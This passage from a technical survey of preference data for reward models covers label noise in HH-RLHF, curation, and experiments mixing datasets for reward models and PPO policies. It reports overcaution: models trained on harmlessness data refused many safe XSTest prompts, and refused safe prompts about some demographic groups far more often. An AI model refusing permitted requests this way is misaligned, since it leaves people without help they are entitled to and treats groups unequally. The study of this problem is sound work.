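The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers gives a rough estimate of how often they mislabelled pairs. If both groups made random mistakes equally often, each would have mislabelled about a quarter of the pairs, since 0.245² + 0.755² = 0.63. If the researchers made no mistakes, the crowdworkers mislabelled 37%. Some of the disagreement may also come from near-ties or different ideas of what counts as helpful.

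In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues estimated the label noise in HH-RLHF without new human labels. They trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response had a higher average score across the ten models than the chosen one, even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

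Some of these labels are plainly mistakes. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the chosen response was "That's a tough one." and the rejected one was a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair was −5.86. In other pairs, the two responses are almost equally good. For example, both replies to a request for a running routine asked what kind the user wanted, and their average gap was 0.0027.

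Wang and colleagues checked the measure against GPT-4's judgement on held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest gaps. They also split the training data into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and models trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths turned them into useful training data.

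The estimate of 25% is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish mistakes from minority opinions. If a fifth of the crowdworkers consistently preferred brief answers, ten models trained on everyone's labels would learn the majority's preference and mark the minority's pairs as wrong. GPT-4's labels might well match the majority's too. Flipping the minority's labels would improve accuracy on the held-out pairs, which mostly follow the majority, but it would also erase a preference that some people had.

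The correction also affected policies. Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest tenth of labels, trained reward models with and without an added margin for clear preferences, and used these models for PPO. GPT-4 judged that the resulting policies beat the baseline policy in 59 to 66% of harmlessness comparisons and lost in at most 10%. On helpfulness, they won 20 to 28% of comparisons and lost 16 to 20%, and most of the comparisons were ties. None of these runs included the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and its absence may have exaggerated the damage done by a noisy reward model.

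An alternative to flipping is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain:

loss = −(1 − α) × log σ(d) − α × log σ(−d),

where d is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, so the reward model gains nothing by becoming more certain than that. Smoothing doesn't require the developer to know which labels are wrong, but it can't repair a reversed standard because it treats all labels alike.

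### Adding noise on purpose

Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random to test how label noise affects reward models. They concluded that performance holds up until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. The table gives the share of peak accuracy that remained with 30% of labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT, 350M parameters | TinyLlama, 1B | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2 Chat, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
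| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS arena votes | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Calling some of these results "robust" overstates them. A reward model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 95% of it falls to 66.5%, and one that keeps 78.9% falls to 55%. Even the smaller loss, 3.5 points, is bigger than most of the effects developers look for when they compare mixtures.

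Reward models trained on HH-RLHF lost the most accuracy with three of the four base models. As noise increased, their predicted probabilities also moved towards 50% faster than those of models trained on UltraFeedback or PKU-SafeRLHF, although models trained on the arena votes showed a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF's labels may have been noisier to begin with, but they don't estimate how noisy. Their result fits the 25% figure. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, flipping 30% at random would make 40% wrong, which is at the upper end of the range where performance breaks down.

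Accuracy also understates the harm from noise, because a reward model can rank most pairs correctly while its scores move closer together, which slows the policy's training. However, overconfidence fell when 30% of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped, with the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy dropping from 18.3 to 8.6 points.

### An audit of the harmlessness labels

A reward model can learn something a developer doesn't want even from a correct label. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 chosen responses, a tenth of those in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, and asked whether each was acceptable regardless of the rejected alternative.

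Only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model failed, such as by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the worker had presumably chosen them because the other response was worse. The auditors read each conversation once, without a second opinion, so the exact shares are uncertain, but even a large error would leave acceptable responses in a small minority.

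These figures don't measure label noise, because Anthropic asked workers to compare two responses, and preferring gibberish to a racist joke is reasonable. Problems arise when a developer treats "less harmful than the alternative" as "what a good assistant would do". A reward model that learns from thousands of such pairs may reward responses that show no understanding of the prompt. In-house labellers who compare two competent responses apply a different standard, even if their guidelines define harm in the same way.

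The workers also interpreted harm very differently. Some prompts asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, or whether time only flows forward. The dataset doesn't record severity, so every pair counts equally in training.

### Refusals and demographic groups

Chehbouni and colleagues then tested what policies learn from the dataset. They picked three older language models because these had little previous safety training, and trained them first to imitate the chosen responses and then with DPO. They trained one variant of each model on only the helpfulness data, one on the full dataset, and one on a version that excluded every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "old". The table shows how often the models refused the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest.

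| Base model and data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, helpful only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large, full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large, filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B, helpful only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
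| OPT 2.7B, filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

All three models learned to refuse from the harmlessness data, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. Some of these were not real refusals, because the auditors searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models trained on the full data often apologised for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 model trained on the full data, against 0.1% for the one trained only on the helpful data. This would be expected if the models copied the failed responses that make up almost half of the chosen ones.

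Refusal rates also varied across groups. The team took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and rewrote each prompt once for each of the 50 identity terms. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% of those with "older" and 30% of those with "young". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" occur more often in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness part, so the models seem to have learned to associate some groups with harmful requests.

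Filtering out the identity terms lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost every group, which supports this explanation. But it also lowered GPT-2's refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 12 points, slightly more than the 10.6-point drop on safe ones, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker general tendency to refuse. The auditors present the filtered data as a test of the cause and do not recommend it as a better dataset.

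The experiment trained policies with DPO and did not use a reward model, so the rates may not carry over to RLHF, but the association could. Because the association is consistent in the data, adding more of the same pairs would strengthen it. A developer would have to counter it with in-house pairs in which a helpful answer about a minority group is preferred to a refusal.

### More pairs or better labels

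In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment on the quality of public preference data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to correct or discard the bad labels. Language models had written the prompts or responses in over 99% of the pairs.

The team started from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs. In each of eight rounds, people checked a sample using a detailed protocol. For each checked pair that the current reward model got wrong, the team fetched eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool, but only one if the model had been right with 90% confidence. Several language models then relabelled the fetched pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already checked.

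In a second stage, the team used the results to filter millions of pairs without further human work. They trained one reward model only on human-checked pairs and kept a public pair if its original label agreed with that model and with at least one other automatic judge.

The table gives average scores on reward model benchmarks through the first stage for an early version of the project, which had 16 million pairs.

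| Training pairs | Seed | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected labels flipped | 73.0 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |

Uncurated data raised the score by only about 2 points. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million more uncurated pairs in the second stage, the reward model still did not outperform the one trained on the seed set. With curation, the score kept rising, with the biggest gains in the second stage. The team later found that a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early mixture, outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

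Flipping labels helped in every round. In the final project, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million curated pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and adding flipped pairs from the 14 million discarded ones raised this to 88.6. Human judges checking samples agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it flipped. When the team filtered with its two previous reward models instead, agreement on flipped pairs was only 60%, so flipping depends on a reward model that human-checked labels have already made reliable.

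This result is relevant to in-house mixing because the human-checked pairs acted as an in-house standard, and the pipeline brought public labels into line with it before training. The pipeline would correct random mistakes and differences of opinion in the same way, and we can't tell from the benchmark scores how many of each there were. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the process may have discarded valid minority preferences. They also report, without giving figures, that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format, as one would expect from the hidden context discussed earlier.

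### Which part of curation helped

To measure the effect of each step separately, Liu and colleagues repeated a single round with different kinds of curation. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which they say may be noise. Human curation added 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. These gains came even though the filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one.

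How much human labels helped, however, depended on the information and tools annotators had. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and two responses. It reached 72.1 when they had notes on what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and 74.2 when they could check the facts with search engines, language models and code execution. The subsets used for these tests differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance. HH-RLHF's workers labelled under conditions close to the first, which produced the smallest gain.

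In a separate check, unaided annotators agreed with the verified labels on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones, while language models alone agreed on 75% and 63%. Combining annotators, language models and retrieved examples raised agreement to 93% and 84%.

### A ranking of public datasets

Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each of nearly 40 public datasets, and one on all of them together. The table shows a selection of these models, and the last column is their accuracy on 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

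| Training data | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix | 69.4 | 84.2 | 63.1 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 | 79.5 | 65.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 | 85.0 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 | 87.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 | 83.7 | 61.5 |
| Arena votes (100,000) | 61.7 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | 44.8 | 51.3 | 41.9 |

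The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF came last, at 41.9% on arena votes. Noise alone would leave a reward model near 50%, and with 16,000 test pairs, a gap of 8 points can't be sampling error. The model must have learned a preference that most arena visitors reject, probably for short or evasive replies. We can't infer anything from this about the helpfulness part, which the ranking doesn't list separately.

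Training on arena votes produced the best result on other arena votes but a poor average result. A developer who wants to satisfy arena users would therefore rank these datasets quite differently from one who wants factual correctness.

Pooling all the datasets produced neither a large gain nor a severe loss. Only two individual datasets beat the combined set, the better one by half a point. The dataset that performed worst alone did little visible damage as part of a much larger pool. But the datasets vary greatly in size, and none of these comparisons adds public data to a fixed in-house set, so they can't measure the negative transfer from any one source.

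### A small dataset with careful labels

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset of only about 10,000 pairs that was expensive to label. At least three annotators rated every response on five qualities, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best, clarified its guidelines during the project, and excluded about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

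They compared it with other datasets by training the same model, Llama 3 70B, on each. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

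The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 15 points higher overall than the one trained on HH-RLHF, with roughly a tenth as many pairs. The HH-RLHF model did better on ordinary chat and on an optional set of older preference tests (68.8% to 66.5%), but it was weak at telling apart responses that look equally good.

Better labels are only one possible reason for HelpSteer2's result. Stronger models wrote its responses, and its reward model learned to predict five numerical ratings, which carry more information than a single choice. The rating format alone can't explain the result, because the original HelpSteer used the same five ratings and finished last. The original had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three, but the original's responses were also weaker and less varied.

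Extra annotators mainly reduce random mistakes. If each annotator is wrong 25% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 16% of the time. More annotators don't help if they all follow guidelines that the developer would reject. Careful labelling also doesn't guarantee breadth. HelpSteer2 trailed UltraFeedback by 5 points in the Skywork ranking, even though UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model.

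### Pairs without a safety contrast

Safety pairs pose a particular problem when both responses are safe or both are unsafe. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built a safety reward model from three sources:

- 51,166 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, all with one safe and one unsafe response
- 42,393 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data
- 20,034 pairs of their own, which they made from responses whose safety ratings by GPT-3.5 differed by at least 3 points on a 5-point scale

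The total is 113,593 pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF has over 300,000, but in early experiments the pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses lowered accuracy on the team's own test set. Zhang and colleagues looked at these pairs and found little difference in safety between the responses, so they removed the pairs. They did not publish how much accuracy fell.

Meta made the opposite choice for Llama 2. It kept such pairs, which made up 82% of its safety data, although its finished safety model ranked fewer than 60% of them correctly. The two decisions are compatible because the teams apparently had different goals. A red-teaming tool mainly has to recognise unsafe responses, whereas Meta's reward model also had to help a chat model choose the better of two safe answers. A label on a safe pair is useful for that purpose if it reflects helpfulness.

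The mixing ratio may also have affected the result. If Zhang and colleagues had kept all of PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's share of the mixture would have fallen from 37% to about 12%. Their result therefore doesn't prove that the labels on the dropped pairs were bad. They also kept all of Anthropic's pairs, although the audit suggests that both responses are harmful in over 40% of them.

### Prompts as a separate source of harm

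Poor public data can also affect a policy when nobody uses its labels. Amazon's *Rufus-Air* used only the prompts from HH-RLHF, so label errors could not do any damage. Training on the unfiltered prompts still noticeably weakened the policy's coding and instruction following, though the paper gives no figures. Removing examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses cut the set from 112,052 to 75,815. In the final run on the remaining prompts, scores on the monitored instruction-following and mathematics tests moved by at most 1.3 points.

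Before training, the team also scored HH-RLHF's own responses with its reward model, which belongs to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The chosen responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. These averages can hide many mislabelled pairs, but they suggest that the labels from Anthropic's workers, taken as a whole, agree with the scores of a modern reward model trained on carefully checked labels.

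## Reward models trained on mixed versus single sources

A mixture can contain conflicting standards, unfamiliar responses and bad labels, but the extra pairs may also teach the reward model something useful, so only an experiment can determine the net effect. Five research teams have trained reward models on single sources and on mixtures, starting from the same base models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2024) combined six public datasets, and *HAF-RM* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, Fudan University, 2024) pooled five. The other three comparisons come from the papers on RewardBench 2, psychological counselling and OpenGenAlign.

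The table shows whether each team added data to the single source or swapped some of it out.

| Study and base model | Single source | Mixture | Design | Test | Single source → mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, five models of 7–8B | Tulu (270,000 pairs) or Skywork (80,000) | Both in full | Added | RewardBench 2 | Better source 64.5–70.5 → 68.2–73.3 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 13B | UltraFeedback (61,000) | Six sources (260,000) | Added | RewardBench | 61.0 → 79.8 |
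| Ivison and colleagues, Tulu 2 70B | UltraFeedback (61,000) | Six sources (260,000) | Added | RewardBench | 73.6 → 73.9 |
| *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Llama 3.1 8B | Counselling or HelpSteer2 (10,000) | 5,000 of each | Swapped | Average of counselling test and RewardBench | 85.4 or 87.1 → 92.7 |
| *OpenGenAlign*, Llama 3.1 8B | Its own pairs (33,000) | Plus 50,000 public pairs | Added | Its own test | 85.9 → 86.0 |
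| *OpenGenAlign*, Llama 3.1 8B | Public pairs (50,000) | Plus 33,000 of its own | Added | RewardBench | 85.4 → 86.1 |
| *HAF-RM*, Phi-2 and two Mistral 7B models | Each of five datasets (9,000–48,000) | Even sample of all five | Partly swapped | Each dataset's own test | Roughly unchanged |

Mixing doesn't appear to hurt these overall scores, and it sometimes improves them a lot. It does hurt performance on particular skills and in some of the policies that two of the teams trained.

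### Tulu and Skywork data on RewardBench 2

The Tulu preference mix, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 270,000 pairs of responses judged by GPT-4o. The responses come from a wide range of models, including Tulu's own. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on each mix and on both together, and reported the best model for each combination across random seeds and training settings. Three of the base models are Tulu 3 checkpoints taken after successive training stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and reinforcement learning (RL).

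| Base model | Tulu only | Skywork only | Both | Safety, Skywork only → both | Factuality, Skywork only → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 88.0 → 89.8 | 62.9 → 73.3 |
| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 90.4 → 86.0 | 63.2 → 75.2 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 89.3 → 86.4 | 60.2 → 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 | 83.6 → 79.8 | 60.6 → 74.7 |
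| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 92.0 → 89.6 | 62.5 → 74.3 |

The mixture's average score was higher than the better single source's with every one of these base models, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. The largest gain, with Qwen, comes mainly from Ties, a 102-prompt part of the benchmark that tests questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Qwen's Ties score rose from 56.0 with Skywork data alone to 87.6 with the mixture. Its average gain over the other five parts was 4.2 points.

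Adding the Tulu pairs to the Skywork pairs raised factuality scores by 10 to 16 points but lowered safety scores with four of the five base models. It also lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.8 points with all five on Focus, which tests whether a reward model can detect that a response answers a slightly different question. The safety part has 450 prompts, so at 88% accuracy the standard error is 1.5 points, and some of the individual losses could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a drop with four of the five models, although all of them were tested on the same prompts.

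Whether this is negative transfer depends on which data the developer owns. If it owned the Skywork pairs and cared most about safety, adding Tulu would usually have lowered its safety score by 2 to 4 points. If it owned the Tulu pairs, adding Skywork would have raised safety by 1 to 9 points and lowered factuality by no more than about 1. With Tulu 8B SFT as the base model, adding Skywork would also have lowered mathematics by 4.4 points, but the mathematics subset has only 183 prompts.

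Although Tulu supplies 77% of the combined pairs, the mixed models scored much closer to the Skywork-only models than to the Tulu-only models on Focus. On factuality, they beat the Tulu-only models or came within about a point of them. A reward model can apparently learn each skill mostly from the source that is better for that skill, even when that source is smaller. Quantity alone can't explain the gains, since models trained only on the 80,000 Skywork pairs had higher average scores than those trained only on the 270,000 Tulu pairs, with all five base models. This agrees with the Skywork-Reward-V2 experiment, in which millions of uncurated pairs added little.

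### UltraFeedback alone or with five other sources

Ivison and colleagues compared a reward model trained on a mixture of datasets with one trained on only the mixture's UltraFeedback pairs. The mixture has 60,908 pairs each from UltraFeedback, Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, a synthetic dataset. It also has 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer and 6,949 from PRM800k, which contains right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Meta's mixture for Llama 2 also included Stack Exchange and HH-RLHF.

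| Part of RewardBench | 13B, UltraFeedback | 13B, mixture | 70B, UltraFeedback | 70B, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.3 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 94.4 |
| Hard chat | 49.3 | 61.2 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
| Safety | 52.2 | 85.9 | 63.7 | 83.3 |
| Reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 74.8 | 65.9 |

The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was barely better than guessing on safety. UltraFeedback rates helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following but not harm, so the other sources filled a gap. Adding them raised the overall score from 61.0 to 79.8, and safety accounts for about 40% of that rise. A developer whose in-house pairs already cover refusals well would likely see a much smaller improvement.

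At 70 billion parameters, the overall score hardly changed because a gain of 20 points on safety offset losses of 8 to 9 points on hard chat and reasoning. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the Stack Exchange votes caused the losses. RewardBench's reasoning questions are mostly about code, and a larger model has more capacity to fit noisy labels. They did not test this explanation by training a reward model without Stack Exchange.

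The result seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that large reward models handle mixed data better than small ones. Both could be true if larger models are better at distinguishing two standards but also memorise mistakes more easily. The 70B model may also have had less to gain because it was already good at chat.

### Public pairs added to specialist data

*OpenGenAlign* comes closest to testing what developers usually want to know, which is whether adding public data to their own improves a reward model. Its team made 33,000 pairs comparing answers based on web pages, restaurant descriptions written from structured data, and news summaries. OpenAI's o3 model judged the pairs. The team trained one reward model on these pairs, a second on 50,000 pairs from a public pool that includes UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and a third on both sets. On the team's own test, the model trained only on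 the team's pairs was 85.9% accurate, and the model trained on both sets was 86.0% accurate.

The test has 1,500 pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.9 points. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the experiment rules out a loss of 2 points or more but not a loss of 1. Its prompts are also easy to recognise, which is the same weakness as in Anthropic's summarisation control. In-house pairs about everyday chat would be harder to distinguish from public ones.

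Adding the specialist pairs to the public pairs also did not visibly harm general ability. It raised the RewardBench average by 0.7 points, mostly because the reasoning score rose from 90.5% to 92.4%.

The counselling study used a new dataset in which GPT-4o rated responses to people seeking psychological help. It compared three sets of 10,000 pairs: one from this dataset, one from HelpSteer2, and one drawn equally from both.

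| Training pairs | Counselling test | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 counselling | 96.3 | 74.5 | 85.4 |
| 5,000 of each | 95.8 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| 10,000 HelpSteer2 | 85.5 | 88.8 | 87.1 |

The mixture's average is much higher because it covers both sources, while each single-source model did poorly on the test that matched the source it lacked. The mixture trailed the counselling-only model by half a point on the counselling test, despite having half as many counselling pairs, and beat the HelpSteer2-only model by 0.8 points on RewardBench.

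That small lead is probably within the variation between training runs. Elsewhere in the same paper, a Llama 3.1 8B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 86.6% on RewardBench and 81.7% on the counselling test, 2 to 4 points lower than the HelpSteer2-only model in the table. The two models had almost the same training data, because HelpSteer2 contains only about 10,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2-only model used nearly all of them.

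The study also tests adding HelpSteer2 to all 34,329 counselling pairs, which is more useful to a developer with plenty of in-house data. The 8B reward model scored 97.8% on the counselling test when trained on the counselling pairs alone and 97.5% when trained on both datasets. The 3B model scored 98.1% and 97.6%. Both drops are small enough to be chance. But the test uses only the best and worst of four responses to each client, and only where their ratings differ by at least a point out of five. Such pairs are easy to rank, so the score would probably not reflect damage to finer judgements.

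In the other direction, adding the counselling pairs to HelpSteer2 raised RewardBench accuracy by 2.5 points for the 3B model and 0.6 points for the 8B model. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* attributes the gain partly to safety. On a question about how to remove a spouse's appendix at home, the original reward model often scored an answer that complied higher, while the one trained with counselling data scored a firm but sympathetic refusal higher. The example is hand-picked, and the paper does not measure how much of the gain came from such cases.

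### Five datasets in one pool

*HAF-RM* proposes a training method that combines the usual reward model loss with a DPO loss, but its control experiments are more relevant here. The team trained standard reward models and DPO models on each of five datasets separately, then on an even sample of all five. The datasets were the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, a second safety dataset, human preferences from AlpacaFarm, and Chatbot Arena votes.

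The smallest dataset has 8,722 training pairs and the largest has 47,625, so unless the team repeated pairs, the mixture could include at most 18% of the largest. Standard reward models trained on the mixture were still roughly as accurate on each dataset as those trained on that dataset alone, although the mixture included both halves of HH-RLHF, which are known to conflict.

The single-dataset results were erratic. A standard reward model based on Mistral 7B scored 64.2% on arena votes, while one based on Phi-2, which has less than half as many parameters, scored 79.3%. With this much variation, a loss of a few points from mixing would be hard to detect.

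The DPO models did much worse when trained on the pooled data, with large drops on arena votes and helpfulness. The team attributes this to DPO fitting the most prominent features of the pooled data and neglecting the rest. Experiments that mix data for DPO may therefore overstate how much mixing harms a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Policies trained with mixed reward models

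Malik and colleagues used PPO to train an initial policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on prompts from the Tulu preference mix. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills. The table groups their reward models by base model and training data, and omits three that they deliberately spoiled with reversed labels. The best-of-16 scores come from a separate set of tests and use responses from the policy before PPO.

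| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six based on Tulu SFT, Tulu data | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three based on Tulu SFT or RL, both sources | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
| Two based on Tulu SFT, Skywork data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| One based on Llama Instruct, Tulu data | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Two based on Llama Instruct, both sources | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

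The most direct comparison is between two reward models based on Tulu 8B SFT and trained with identical settings. The one trained on Tulu data alone scored 60.0 on the benchmark, and the one trained on the mixture scored 67.9. The policy score rose from 59.5 to 60.4, but most of that rise could be chance, because another Tulu-only reward model with the same settings led to a policy score of 60.3. Averaged over all the runs in the first two rows, the policies scored 60.1 with Tulu data alone and 60.0 with the mixture. The best policy came from a Tulu-only reward model that scored just 55.6 on the benchmark.

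Reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored about 2 points lower, even though the reward models themselves had higher benchmark scores than any Tulu-only reward model with the same base. They had not trained on the Tulu prompts that PPO used. Once the training set included the matching Tulu pairs, adding the Skywork pairs did no detectable harm. This suggests that replacing in-house data with public data is riskier for a developer than adding public data to it.

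A mismatch between the reward model's base model and the policy hurt performance more than either choice of data. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark and best-of-16 scores, but a policy trained with one of them ended at 54.5, barely above its starting score. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original policy.

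Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B on UltraFeedback prompts and averaged its scores on 11 tests, including GSM8K (school math problems) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat).

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
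| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

At 13B, the reward model trained on the mixture scored nearly 19 points higher on RewardBench than the one trained on UltraFeedback alone, but the resulting policy's average was 0.6 points lower. That drop is too small to take seriously. When Ivison and colleagues reran the 13B UltraFeedback set-up in a separate experiment on training speed, they got an average of 61.7, almost the same as with the mixture. The 70B result is harder to dismiss, because the mixture lowered the GSM8K score by 6.5 points while raising the AlpacaEval 2 score by nearly 5.

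The mixture still did better than expected from the results of its separate sources. In another set of PPO runs, reward models trained only on Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF or Nectar led to policy averages of 57.3, 57.9 and 58.7. Those three sources supplied 70% of the mixture, yet the mixture's policy average was within about a point of the average from UltraFeedback alone. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the single-source runs used prompts from the same dataset as the reward model.

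With the mixed reward models, adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO lowered the average by another 0.7 at both sizes. When PPO used GSM8K's own training questions, both 70B reward models, including the mixed one, significantly improved the policy's mathematics. The poor GSM8K result above therefore doesn't mean that the mixed model couldn't judge mathematics.

*OpenGenAlign* reports no policy result for its mixed reward model, but it does compare PPO against its specialist reward model with PPO against the Llama-based one that Malik and colleagues trained on Tulu and Skywork data. With o3 as the judge, the 8B policy trained against the specialist model beat the original policy in 87.7% of comparisons, and the one trained against the Llama-based model did so in 71.9%. Since o3 also labelled the specialist model's training data, the test favours that model. Even so, a strong public mixture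 evidently did not fully replace preference pairs about the task itself.

### Why better benchmark scores may not improve the policy

A reward model may improve in areas where the policy has little left to learn. The mixture raised the 13B reward model's safety accuracy by 34 points, but Tulu 2 already scored 91.8 on safety before PPO. When the two 13B reward models chose among 16 responses to XSTest prompts, the mixed one's choices scored only 1.6 points higher. The policy had more room to get worse, and a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes lowered its safety score to 79.4.

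Scores averaged over many skills also change little when the preference data changes. Ivison and colleagues trained policies with DPO on 14 preference datasets, and factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point of their original level with every dataset. The overall score averages six categories, so a 3-point improvement in one category raises it by only half a point.

Best-of-16 sampling incorrectly predicted how the 70B reward models would compare after PPO, even though it seems closer to PPO than a benchmark does. In best-of-16, the mixed model selected correct GSM8K answers slightly more often than the UltraFeedback model (67.5% against 67.0%), but its selections scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (19.0 against 22.4). Both differences reversed after PPO. Best-of-16 tests a reward model only on responses that the original policy already writes, whereas PPO changes what the policy writes.

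Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which matters a great deal in PPO. If training could reach the exact optimum of reward minus the drift penalty, it would change the odds between two responses as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp( (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / β ),

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 46% of the time, every right answer has one score and every wrong answer another. With β at 0.05, a score gap of 0.05 would raise the share of right answers to 70%, and a gap of 0.10 would raise it to 86%. Both reward models rank every pair correctly and would be indistinguishable on a benchmark. If the score gap pointed the wrong way, the larger gap would do more damage.

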